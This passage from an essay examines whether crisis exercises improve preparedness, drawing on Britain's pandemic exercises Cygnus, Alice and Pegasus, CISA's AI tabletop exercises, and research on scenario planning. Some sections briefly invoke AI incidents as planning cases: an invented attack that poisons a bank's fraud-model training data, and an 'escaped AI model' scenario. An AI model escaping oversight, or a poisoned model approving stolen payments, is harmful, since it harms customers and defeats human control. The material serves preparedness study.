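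The subcommittee set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to do the work, then never met again. The board's first work plan left out all three ideas that ministers had agreed on. The work was due to finish in early 2018, but in August 2017 the official in charge of emergency planning warned that the health department had not committed enough resources. In April 2018, ministers set out another 12 months of work. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while staff worked on Operation Yellowhammer, the plan for leaving the European Union without a deal.

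The delay spread to the other governments. The Welsh board seems to have decided to wait for the UK board to update the national pandemic strategy, which dated from 2011. In Northern Ireland, officials paused work on hospital and care capacity to prepare for a no-deal Brexit and had not resumed it when Covid-19 emerged.

Two former ministers told the inquiry that Yellowhammer had also helped, because the government recruited about 15,000 extra staff who could move to the pandemic response. The government also increased stocks of critical medicines. These were real benefits, but Hallett concludes that the board would have missed its deadline anyway. The warning about resources supports this, since it came more than a year before the board stopped meeting. Yellowhammer probably got priority for staff because a no-deal exit, unlike a pandemic, had a date. Planning for any AI crisis without a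 date will face the same competition for staff.

The inquiry also blames bureaucracy. Officials wrote plans and guidance instead of providing laboratories, trained staff and beds, and used jargon that disguised unfinished tasks. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, said he had been reassured that the readiness board existed, but a minister also needs to ask what such a board has finished.

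The government lost knowledge because staff and ministers changed often, and secrecy kept outsiders from noticing. Only eight of 42 local resilience forums, the partnerships that coordinate emergency services and councils, took part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, got the Cygnus report only after another organisation took legal action in 2020. It first heard of Alice in 2022, through the inquiry. Its chief executive said that knowing about the possible need for quarantine would have changed local planning.

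### How planning for influenza left other diseases uncovered

Britain had reason to put influenza first because it was the most predictable pandemic threat. The country also had a programme for "high consequence infectious diseases", dangerous illnesses such as Ebola and MERS, but designed it for small outbreaks. Four specialist centres for the airborne diseases had two beds each, and Public Health England considered a few hundred cases "large scale".

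A disease that was new, dangerous and widespread therefore didn't fit either plan. No exercise in any of the four nations had rehearsed a response to one, so nobody had practised mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Cygnus started in week seven of its imagined pandemic, too late to practise stopping the virus. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise also starts too late to practise prevention.

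Exercise Alice covered a small coronavirus outbreak, while Cygnus dealt with a huge influenza pandemic. Anyone comparing the two reports could have asked how Britain would slow a new disease that spread as widely as influenza, but the inquiry found that nobody in the health department or Public Health England did so.

Hallett concludes that Britain would have been far better prepared for Covid-19 if it had acted on its past exercises. This is convincing for the exercises as a group but less so for Cygnus alone, because the government could have acted on all 22 Cygnus lessons and still had no system for mass testing. The neglected actions from Alice, a much smaller exercise, were closer to what the country needed.

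Exercises between 2003 and 2016 repeatedly raised testing, tracing, isolation, border controls and hospital capacity. In June 2003, for instance, an exercise on the coronavirus disease SARS raised contact tracing, protective equipment and the need for a care homes strategy. Officials could have seen that these gaps were still open without knowing which disease was coming. Hindsight does make such warnings look clearer than they were, because the exercises produced many recommendations and an inquiry into Covid-19 will naturally notice the ones that Covid-19 made important.

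South Korea and Taiwan prepared more thoroughly than Britain, but they had been through serious outbreaks of MERS and SARS, which Britain had largely escaped. A real outbreak may persuade governments to spend money when an exercise does not. If so, governments that have not had a serious AI incident will need stronger procedures to make them act on exercise findings.

### Exercise Pegasus

The inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. It said each government should publish its findings within three months of any civil emergency exercise, and an action plan within six months that sets out each step and who will take it. It also recommended that experts from outside government challenge the design of exercises, and that all the reports go into one archive.

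Britain held its next national pandemic exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025, nine years after Cygnus. According to a minister's account in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025), the disease was a new enterovirus from a fictional island, and the three exercise days, on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October, covered its emergence, containment and mitigation. Pegasus avoided two weaknesses of Cygnus by using a disease other than influenza and by letting participants practise the early response.

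The organisers also learned from a warm-up called Exercise Solaris. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reports that 17 local resilience forums took part and complained of inconsistent guidance and limited resources. Their feedback was meant to shape the Pegasus scenario. NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* explains that the Pegasus objectives covered only selected parts of the response where participants were likely to learn something useful. This is sensible, but it means that a good performance in Pegasus wouldn't prove that the country was ready.

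The UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, published in March 2026, draws on early findings from Pegasus, as well as on Covid-19 and the inquiry. It replaces the 2011 strategy, whose review was one of the tasks left unfinished after Cygnus. HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy* reports that about £1 billion of investment in health protection supports the new strategy.

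The full report on Pegasus is due in winter 2026, at least 13 months after the third exercise day, but the inquiry's deadline was three months. The government could reply that the exercise isn't over, since a minister said in January that a final phase on recovery would follow in the summer (Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 15th January 2026* (2026)). However, the deadline means very little if the government can extend it by adding a phase.

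It is also unclear who will have to act on the findings. In December 2025 an MP asked which minister would be responsible for implementing them. The reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Disease Control* (2025), named no individual and said that health ministers would continue to lead. The inquiry had wanted to abolish this arrangement, in which one department leads on each kind of emergency. The health department had also left the actions from Alice unassigned.

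Outsiders can now follow progress more easily. The Scottish Government (2026) has published an update on each of the inquiry's recommendations. The UK Health Security Agency's board receives a yearly summary that includes progress on lessons from earlier incidents and exercises (UKHSA, 2025). The UK Government (2025) has published its own updates and marked as closed the recommendation that it report to Parliament on preparedness at least every three years. This seems premature, since the recommendation calls for repeated reports.

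### CISA's AI exercises and playbook

CISA ran its two AI exercises through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership in which the agency and companies plan for cyberattacks and respond to them together. The first took place on 13 June 2024 in Reston, Virginia, and lasted four hours. Akin Gump's *CISA, JCDC, Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* (2024) reports that more than 50 AI experts took part. About 150 specialists from government, industry and other countries participated across both exercises.

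The scenario in Reston was a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. Players worked through how their organisations would share information and coordinate a response. CISA wanted to find out what such incidents require beyond the usual procedures for cyberattacks.

An invented case shows why the usual procedures might fall short. Suppose criminals tamper with the data that a bank uses to train its fraud-detection model, and the model starts to approve stolen payments. An exercise could take players through the case in three stages:

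1. **Detection.** The bank notices unusual losses, but its network shows no sign of a break-in.
2. **Sharing.** The company that supplied the model needs examples of the bad decisions, which contain customers' private data. Other banks need to know whether their models have the same fault.
3. **Response.** The bank can switch the model off and delay millions of payments, or keep it running and lose more money.

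In the second stage, each organisation needs something different. Lucas makes a similar point about CISA's tabletop in *Thoughts*. He says the agency ran it very well, but that "information sharing" is too broad a problem and organisers should first identify what each party lacks. This is good advice, because a company asked simply to share more information can't tell what would help.

CISA published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025, seven months after the first exercise. According to CISA's announcement, the playbook guides partners on voluntarily reporting AI incidents and weaknesses, and explains what the agency may do with the information. CISA had planned the playbook before the first exercise, so it already had a use for the findings. The British readiness board finished much less in nearly three years, although its task was far harder than writing a guide.

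There is no public sign that CISA has updated the playbook since, or that anyone has used it in a real incident. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 would have been an obvious time to use it. Companies may have used it privately, since much of what they share with CISA is confidential. But CISA doesn't report even the total number of times companies have used the playbook, so outsiders can't judge whether the exercises achieved anything.

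CISA, the agency behind the playbook, has become weaker. *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) describes it as still recovering from major workforce cuts. In October, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA had no visible role in the government's latest AI security project. The agency still does some work on the subject, and it helped write the 2026 guidance on incidents during AI training.

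The fate of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative is less clear. In July 2026 CISA set up ANCHOR-CI, a new framework for sharing information and coordinating with companies that run critical infrastructure (Edwards (2026), in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). It is uncertain whether ANCHOR-CI will take over any of the collaborative's work on AI. In November CISA's acting chief named partnerships among the agency's priorities (Geller (2026), in *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*). That suggests continued interest but gives no information about the playbook.

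The playbook also depends on a 2015 law that gives companies legal protection when they share information about cyber threats. Geller (2026), in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, reports that industry associations want Congress to renew the law for another ten years and say that AI makes this urgent. If the protection lapsed, a company's lawyers might advise against following the playbook.

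### What helps a finding survive

| | Cygnus | Alice | Pegasus | CISA's exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | A board led by two departments | Nobody | The health department, but no named minister | CISA |
| Deadline | Early 2018, missed | None known | Full report due in winter 2026 | None known for an update |
| Money | Too little, by officials' own account | None known | About £1 billion behind the wider strategy | Staff cuts after publication |
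| Publication | Limited until legal action in 2020 | Little known until 2022 | Early findings used in the strategy | Playbook published |
| Repeat | Nine years later | A Scottish MERS exercise in 2018 | At least every three years, if the government follows the inquiry | A second exercise within months |

Cygnus had an owner and a deadline, and at least some of its lessons led to finished work, whereas the most useful actions from Alice, which had neither, came to nothing. This suggests that naming an owner helps, although Cygnus was also much bigger and had ministers' attention. The owner also has to answer to somebody. When the readiness board stopped meeting, the ministerial subcommittee above it had already been inactive for more than a year, so it couldn't ask why.

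Governments seem to find it easier to act on findings that call for a document than on those that require money for staff or equipment, which may stand idle for years. The British board finished a draft emergency law, among other work, but plans for extra hospital and care capacity stayed incomplete. CISA also produced a document. The health department's research arm spends more than £1 billion a year, but between 2009 and January 2020 it committed only about £3.8 million to studies that researchers could start as soon as a pandemic struck. There are exceptions to this pattern, since the board also failed to update the 2011 strategy, which was only a document.

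The case for publication is plausible but less well supported. Hallett says only that wider publication "may have triggered" a response from others. The Local Government Association's evidence shows that publication could help by alerting councils to problems they couldn't otherwise prepare for. However, publishing its playbook didn't protect CISA from cuts.

Repeating an exercise helps only if the organisers start from the previous list of gaps. British officials held repeated exercises and kept finding the same problems. CISA, by contrast, used its second exercise to test the draft that came out of the first.

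These conditions can apply to a small gap in AI preparedness. Suppose an exercise reveals that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has no out-of-hours contact at the large cloud providers. The centre's head could be responsible for closing the gap within three months and fund a duty officer to keep a list of contacts current. The government could publish that the list exists without publishing the phone numbers. An outside evaluator could then call every number at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and report to ministers how many people answered.

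## Research on whether exercises and scenario planning improve decisions

Closing the gaps an exercise identifies helps only if the gaps are real. Many studies report that participants valued an exercise or learned from it, but there is little good evidence that exercises improve the response to a real crisis. There seems to be even less evidence on whether exercises find gaps that a cheaper method would miss.

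### How officials evaluate an exercise

The manual *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020) sets out the standard American method, which governments, companies and charities can all use. Planners first choose the exercise's objectives and the capabilities it will assess. For each capability, they set a target that specifies a task, a scale and a time limit. The manual's example is to assess, contain and begin cleaning up a given number of hazardous spills within a given time. For the escaped model described earlier, an equivalent target might be to reach the duty officers of five cloud providers within two hours of a developer's report.

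Evaluators bring a guide that lists the targets and tasks, and record what players say or do. Afterwards they compare what happened with what should have happened under existing plans, and look for the root cause of any difference. They put their findings in a draft after-action report. Participating organisations then meet to agree on an improvement plan that gives each corrective action an owner and a deadline. According to FEMA, these actions should improve plans and build capabilities.

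Setting targets in advance is a strength because it stops evaluators from deciding afterwards what counted as success. But the comparison with existing plans works best for emergencies that already have them. If nobody has a plan for an escaped AI model, evaluators can record the players' confusion but have little to measure it against. Each organisation also sets its own targets, and senior leaders review the draft findings, so an easy target can produce a flattering report.

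Completing a corrective action doesn't necessarily close the gap it was meant to address. The manual's sample corrective action is a seminar to end confusion among the organisations that respond to chemical spills in a fictional city. Its two deadlines are for planning the seminar and deciding whom to invite. The city could meet both deadlines and still have confused responders, so the manual also tells organisations to validate completed actions.

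This method does not show whether a desk review would have found the same problems, or whether the players will do better in a real emergency. The evaluation techniques have had little testing, and *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* concludes that their effectiveness is unknown, apart from some support for video recording.

### From satisfied participants to better responses

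An exercise can succeed in several ways, and success in one doesn't guarantee success in the next.

| Outcome | Amount of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Participants were satisfied | A lot | People can enjoy an exercise that teaches them nothing |
| Participants learned something | A fair amount | Much of it concerns students or health workers |
| Somebody closed the gaps | Mostly case histories | The gaps might have been closed anyway |
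| The response to a real crisis was better | Very little | Researchers rely on what responders say about themselves |

*Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) found only 15 studies that offered lessons on how to run such exercises. Ten described a single exercise, and many relied on feedback from participants or the reflections of its designers. Only six gave enough information to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria. The review looked for advice on design rather than estimates of effects, but it also describes the impact on real emergencies as an "underdeveloped area of research".

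There is better evidence that exercises help people learn. *Training Nurses for Disasters* covers an experiment in which 40 nursing students prepared for a bioterrorist attack through either a simulation or a traditional workshop. Both groups improved, but the simulation group remembered more and had better practical skills. Because both groups received training, this is stronger evidence for simulation than a before-and-after test would be. But the study was small, and nurses can practise procedures that experts already know to be right, which officials facing a new kind of AI crisis usually can't do.

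A closer parallel is *Learning through games?*, which tested policymakers and experts before and after an exercise on European climate policy. It used concept maps, diagrams in which people show how they think ideas are connected, and found "limited evidence for learning". This is disappointing because organisers often recommend exercises as a way to educate officials.

Evidence on whether exercises lead officials to close policy gaps comes mainly from case histories, such as that of Exercise Cygnus. Most of the lessons from Cygnus had not been fully implemented when Covid-19 arrived. Even a complete list of closed gaps would not show how many of them officials would have closed without the exercise.

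Researchers rarely get to study a real response, but they could after the Manchester Arena bombing. In March 2017, health services in Manchester held two exercises on a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals. One was a tabletop with 108 participants, and the other simulated a suicide bombing and gun attack at the airport. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the arena, and 116 more needed hospital treatment.

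Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed health workers who had responded to the 2017 terrorist attacks. They received 86 replies, 79 of them about Manchester, and interviewed 21 people. Staff who had taken part in an exercise felt better prepared than those who had not. They said they followed the plan they had recently practised, felt confident in their roles and helped colleagues who had missed the exercises.

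Skryabina and colleagues call this "strong objective evidence", which overstates it. They mainly measured the staff's own views of their training, equipment, roles and performance, rather than outcomes such as how quickly patients reached the right hospital. Most of the tabletop's participants were commanders, who might have felt better prepared even without the exercise. But participants also helped their colleagues, which would have made the difference between the groups look smaller than it was.

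The study makes it plausible that a recent, realistic exercise can help. But a bombing two months after a rehearsal of a bombing is an unusually favourable case, and few AI exercises will match the next crisis so closely.

### Experiments on scenario planning

There is also little research on scenarios. Phadnis (2017) found only three experiments on whether scenario planning affected managerial judgement, all with students. Two tested whether it changed people's confidence and reached opposite conclusions. It isn't obvious which result planners should want, since some ministers are overconfident and others are too unsure to act.

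The third experiment, Meissner and Wulf's *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (2013), had more encouraging results. It tested 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on how the same facts are worded. For example, a minister might approve a shutdown that "keeps 90% of hospitals running" but reject one that "cuts off 10% of hospitals". Scenario planning also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but Phadnis notes that the students rated that quality themselves.

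Executives may respond differently from students. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes a workshop in which executives made strategic choices before and after considering scenarios. Their confidence didn't change, but their choices often did, usually towards more flexible options.

This is useful evidence that scenarios can influence decisions, although it doesn't show that the new decisions were better. Flexibility has a drawback, since a government that keeps all its options open may put off the measures that take longest to build. Researchers would need to follow the executives' choices for years to judge them. Phadnis mentions a field study that linked scenario planning to faster company growth, but growing companies may have more money to spend on planning.

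### The case against games as evidence

Researchers have disagreed about what people can learn from crisis games since at least 1964. *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), a blog post, describes an exchange that year between RAND researchers Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones. Levine worried that players would start to treat a plausible scenario as a probable one. He also expected readers to mistake a game's result for a confirmed policy conclusion if the wording allowed it.

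Designers can easily build the result into an exercise. In *How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?* (1996), Edward Parson defends such exercises but admits that designers can bias them through their choice of players, unintentional hints, or their view of what is relevant. As an example of deliberate abuse, he cites the rigged war games that helped mislead senior Japanese decision-makers into approving the Midway operation in 1942. Designers usually don't intend to mislead, as with the AI games whose scoring rules encourage a race.

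Players also know that a bad decision in a game won't kill anyone or end a career, so they may take risks that they would avoid in office. But Parson warns that officials who treat the exercise as part of their real work may withhold information or argue for whatever helps their side in outside negotiations.

Finally, one run of an exercise is one observation, however many people take part. *A scenario of solar geoengineering governance* (Schenuit, 2021) describes two groups that received the same scenario, in which vulnerable countries start reflecting sunlight away from the Earth to cool it. The groups proposed different policies, largely because their worldviews and assumptions about geopolitics differed. If the organisers had run only one group, they could have mistaken that group's views for a finding about the problem.

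The vividness of a game makes people more likely to draw overconfident lessons from it, because they remember dramatic events better than warnings about sample size. Parson replies that leaders also draw overconfident lessons from real crises, which are also few and vivid. Organisers can at least rerun a game under different conditions.

### What games can find

Parson defends games mainly as a way to find questions, options and overlooked facts. He thinks they can't make predictions or test hypotheses, and that using them that way leads to serious errors. One of his examples, of an overlooked fact, comes from Schelling. During a game about a Soviet invasion of northern Iran, a military planner realised that Tehran had ten times as much usable jet fuel as planners had thought, because households cooked with kerosene, an acceptable substitute.

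Anyone could check the fuel supply afterwards, so it didn't matter that the invasion was imaginary or that the game took place only once. Many policy gaps can be checked in the same way. If players find that no law lets a minister cut off a rented computer, a lawyer can confirm it without trusting the game. The objections are much more serious for claims about how often something will happen or how well a policy will work.

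Games can also show designers what other people fail to notice. Schelling compared this to drawing a picture with a hidden face, where the artist can't judge how hard the face is to find because they already know where it is. Similarly, someone who writes an emergency plan may need an exercise to learn that nobody else can follow it.

Players don't always do what an exercise's designers expect. *A Global Climate-Change Policy Exercise* (Parson, 1996) describes a test with 25 participants in four teams representing the European Union, Russia, China and the United States. The designers gave the American team reasons to favour geoengineering, but no team would do more than set up an institution to study it. The designers also invented a European panic about a new ice age, but the European team decided it wasn't a crisis. The players themselves proposed that willing countries choose their own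 climate measures and review one another's progress.

Parson and Reynolds describe a later exercise on unauthorised geoengineering in *What if someone just does it?* About 60 people worked in eight teams, with two teams on each of four scenarios. Many participants were sceptical of the technology or strongly opposed to it, yet every team tried to bring the programme under control rather than shut it down. The organisers treat this as a hopeful suggestion, and say that such methods don't produce "validated empirical results". Their caution seems right, because the teams had the same organisers and worked side by side at one summer school.

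Parson is less enthusiastic about using games to teach decision-makers. The blog post *Parson* (2007) summarises a chapter in which he points out that this assumes the designers understand the problem better than the officials do. That is doubtful for a crisis that has never happened.

A few good discoveries don't show how often games produce them, or whether a careful researcher could have found the same facts by telephone. Parson concedes that an apparent insight may be wrong, already well known or a product of the exercise's design. Researchers could test the hypothesis that games reveal what other methods miss.

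Some wargames are designed so that researchers can compare runs under different conditions. In *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, Niblack and Kanter (1990) describe a RAND game that they designed to record play and to rerun with key variables changed. More recently, researchers have built crisis wargames with treatment and control versions, like a medical trial. Publishing the designs and data of wargames would also help. Jacquelyn Schneider, who studies wargames, told the Hoover Institution that she had to publish the full design and data of a three-year series so that others could replicate it, something the US Defense Department generally doesn't do.

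### A stronger test for an AI exercise

A government could test an AI exercise by comparing it with a desk review of the same scenario. The numbers below are invented.

In a desk review before the exercise, two lawyers and two officials each spend 36 hours listing the gaps they can find, then seal the list. In the exercise, six groups of 12 people play for two hours. Both methods use 144 hours of experts' time, so the exercise can't find more gaps merely because experts spent longer on it. The exercise's designers don't see the desk review, and they seal their own list of the gaps they expect players to find.

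The six groups have different members, use the same script and don't talk to one another. Several groups are necessary because any one of them can easily overlook something. If each group has a 30% chance of noticing a particular gap, the chance that all six miss it is about 12% (0.7^6), compared with 70% for a single group.

Someone then merges the lists and removes any sign of where each gap came from. Outside judges ask the responsible agencies to produce the law, plan or contact that is supposedly missing, and count the gap as real if the agencies can't. The judges need security clearance to see classified plans. The organisers also add ten false gaps, such as claims that the government lacks powers it already has, to check that the judges don't accept everything.

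A year later, the judges look for proof that each real gap is closed.

| Who found the gap | Listed | Judged real | Closed after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Desk review only | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Exercise only | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 36 | 25 | 10 |

The desk review found 17 real gaps, and the exercise added eight, an increase of 47%. But half of the possible gaps identified only in the exercise were false alarms, compared with 15% of those on the desk review's list. If three of the eight were on the designers' sealed list, the government could have learned about those three by asking the designers, and the players discovered only the other five.

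If the six runs cost £240,000, the government paid £30,000 for each additional real gap and £120,000 for each one that somebody then closed. Whether that is good value depends on how important the gaps were. Finding a missing emergency power could easily justify the whole cost, but finding two missing phone numbers probably wouldn't. The judges should therefore rate each gap's importance before they learn who found it.

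The groups' results can also be used to estimate how many gaps they all missed. Ecologists estimate the number of unseen species from how many they have seen only once and how many only twice, and the same method works here. Suppose that, of the 20 real gaps the exercise found, six were raised by only one group each and five by exactly two. With six groups, the estimate of unseen gaps is (5/6) × 6² ÷ (2 × 5) = 3. This is a rough minimum, and it excludes gaps that the scenario gave nobody a reason to notice.

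The table doesn't show whether taking part makes officials more likely to act. To test that, the organisers could pick 20 officials who are each responsible for one known gap, invite ten at random to play, and send the other ten only the written findings. Suppose seven of the players and three of the readers close their gaps within a year. An outcome at least this favourable to the players would occur about 9% of the time even if playing made no difference, so the government should repeat the trial before relying on the result.
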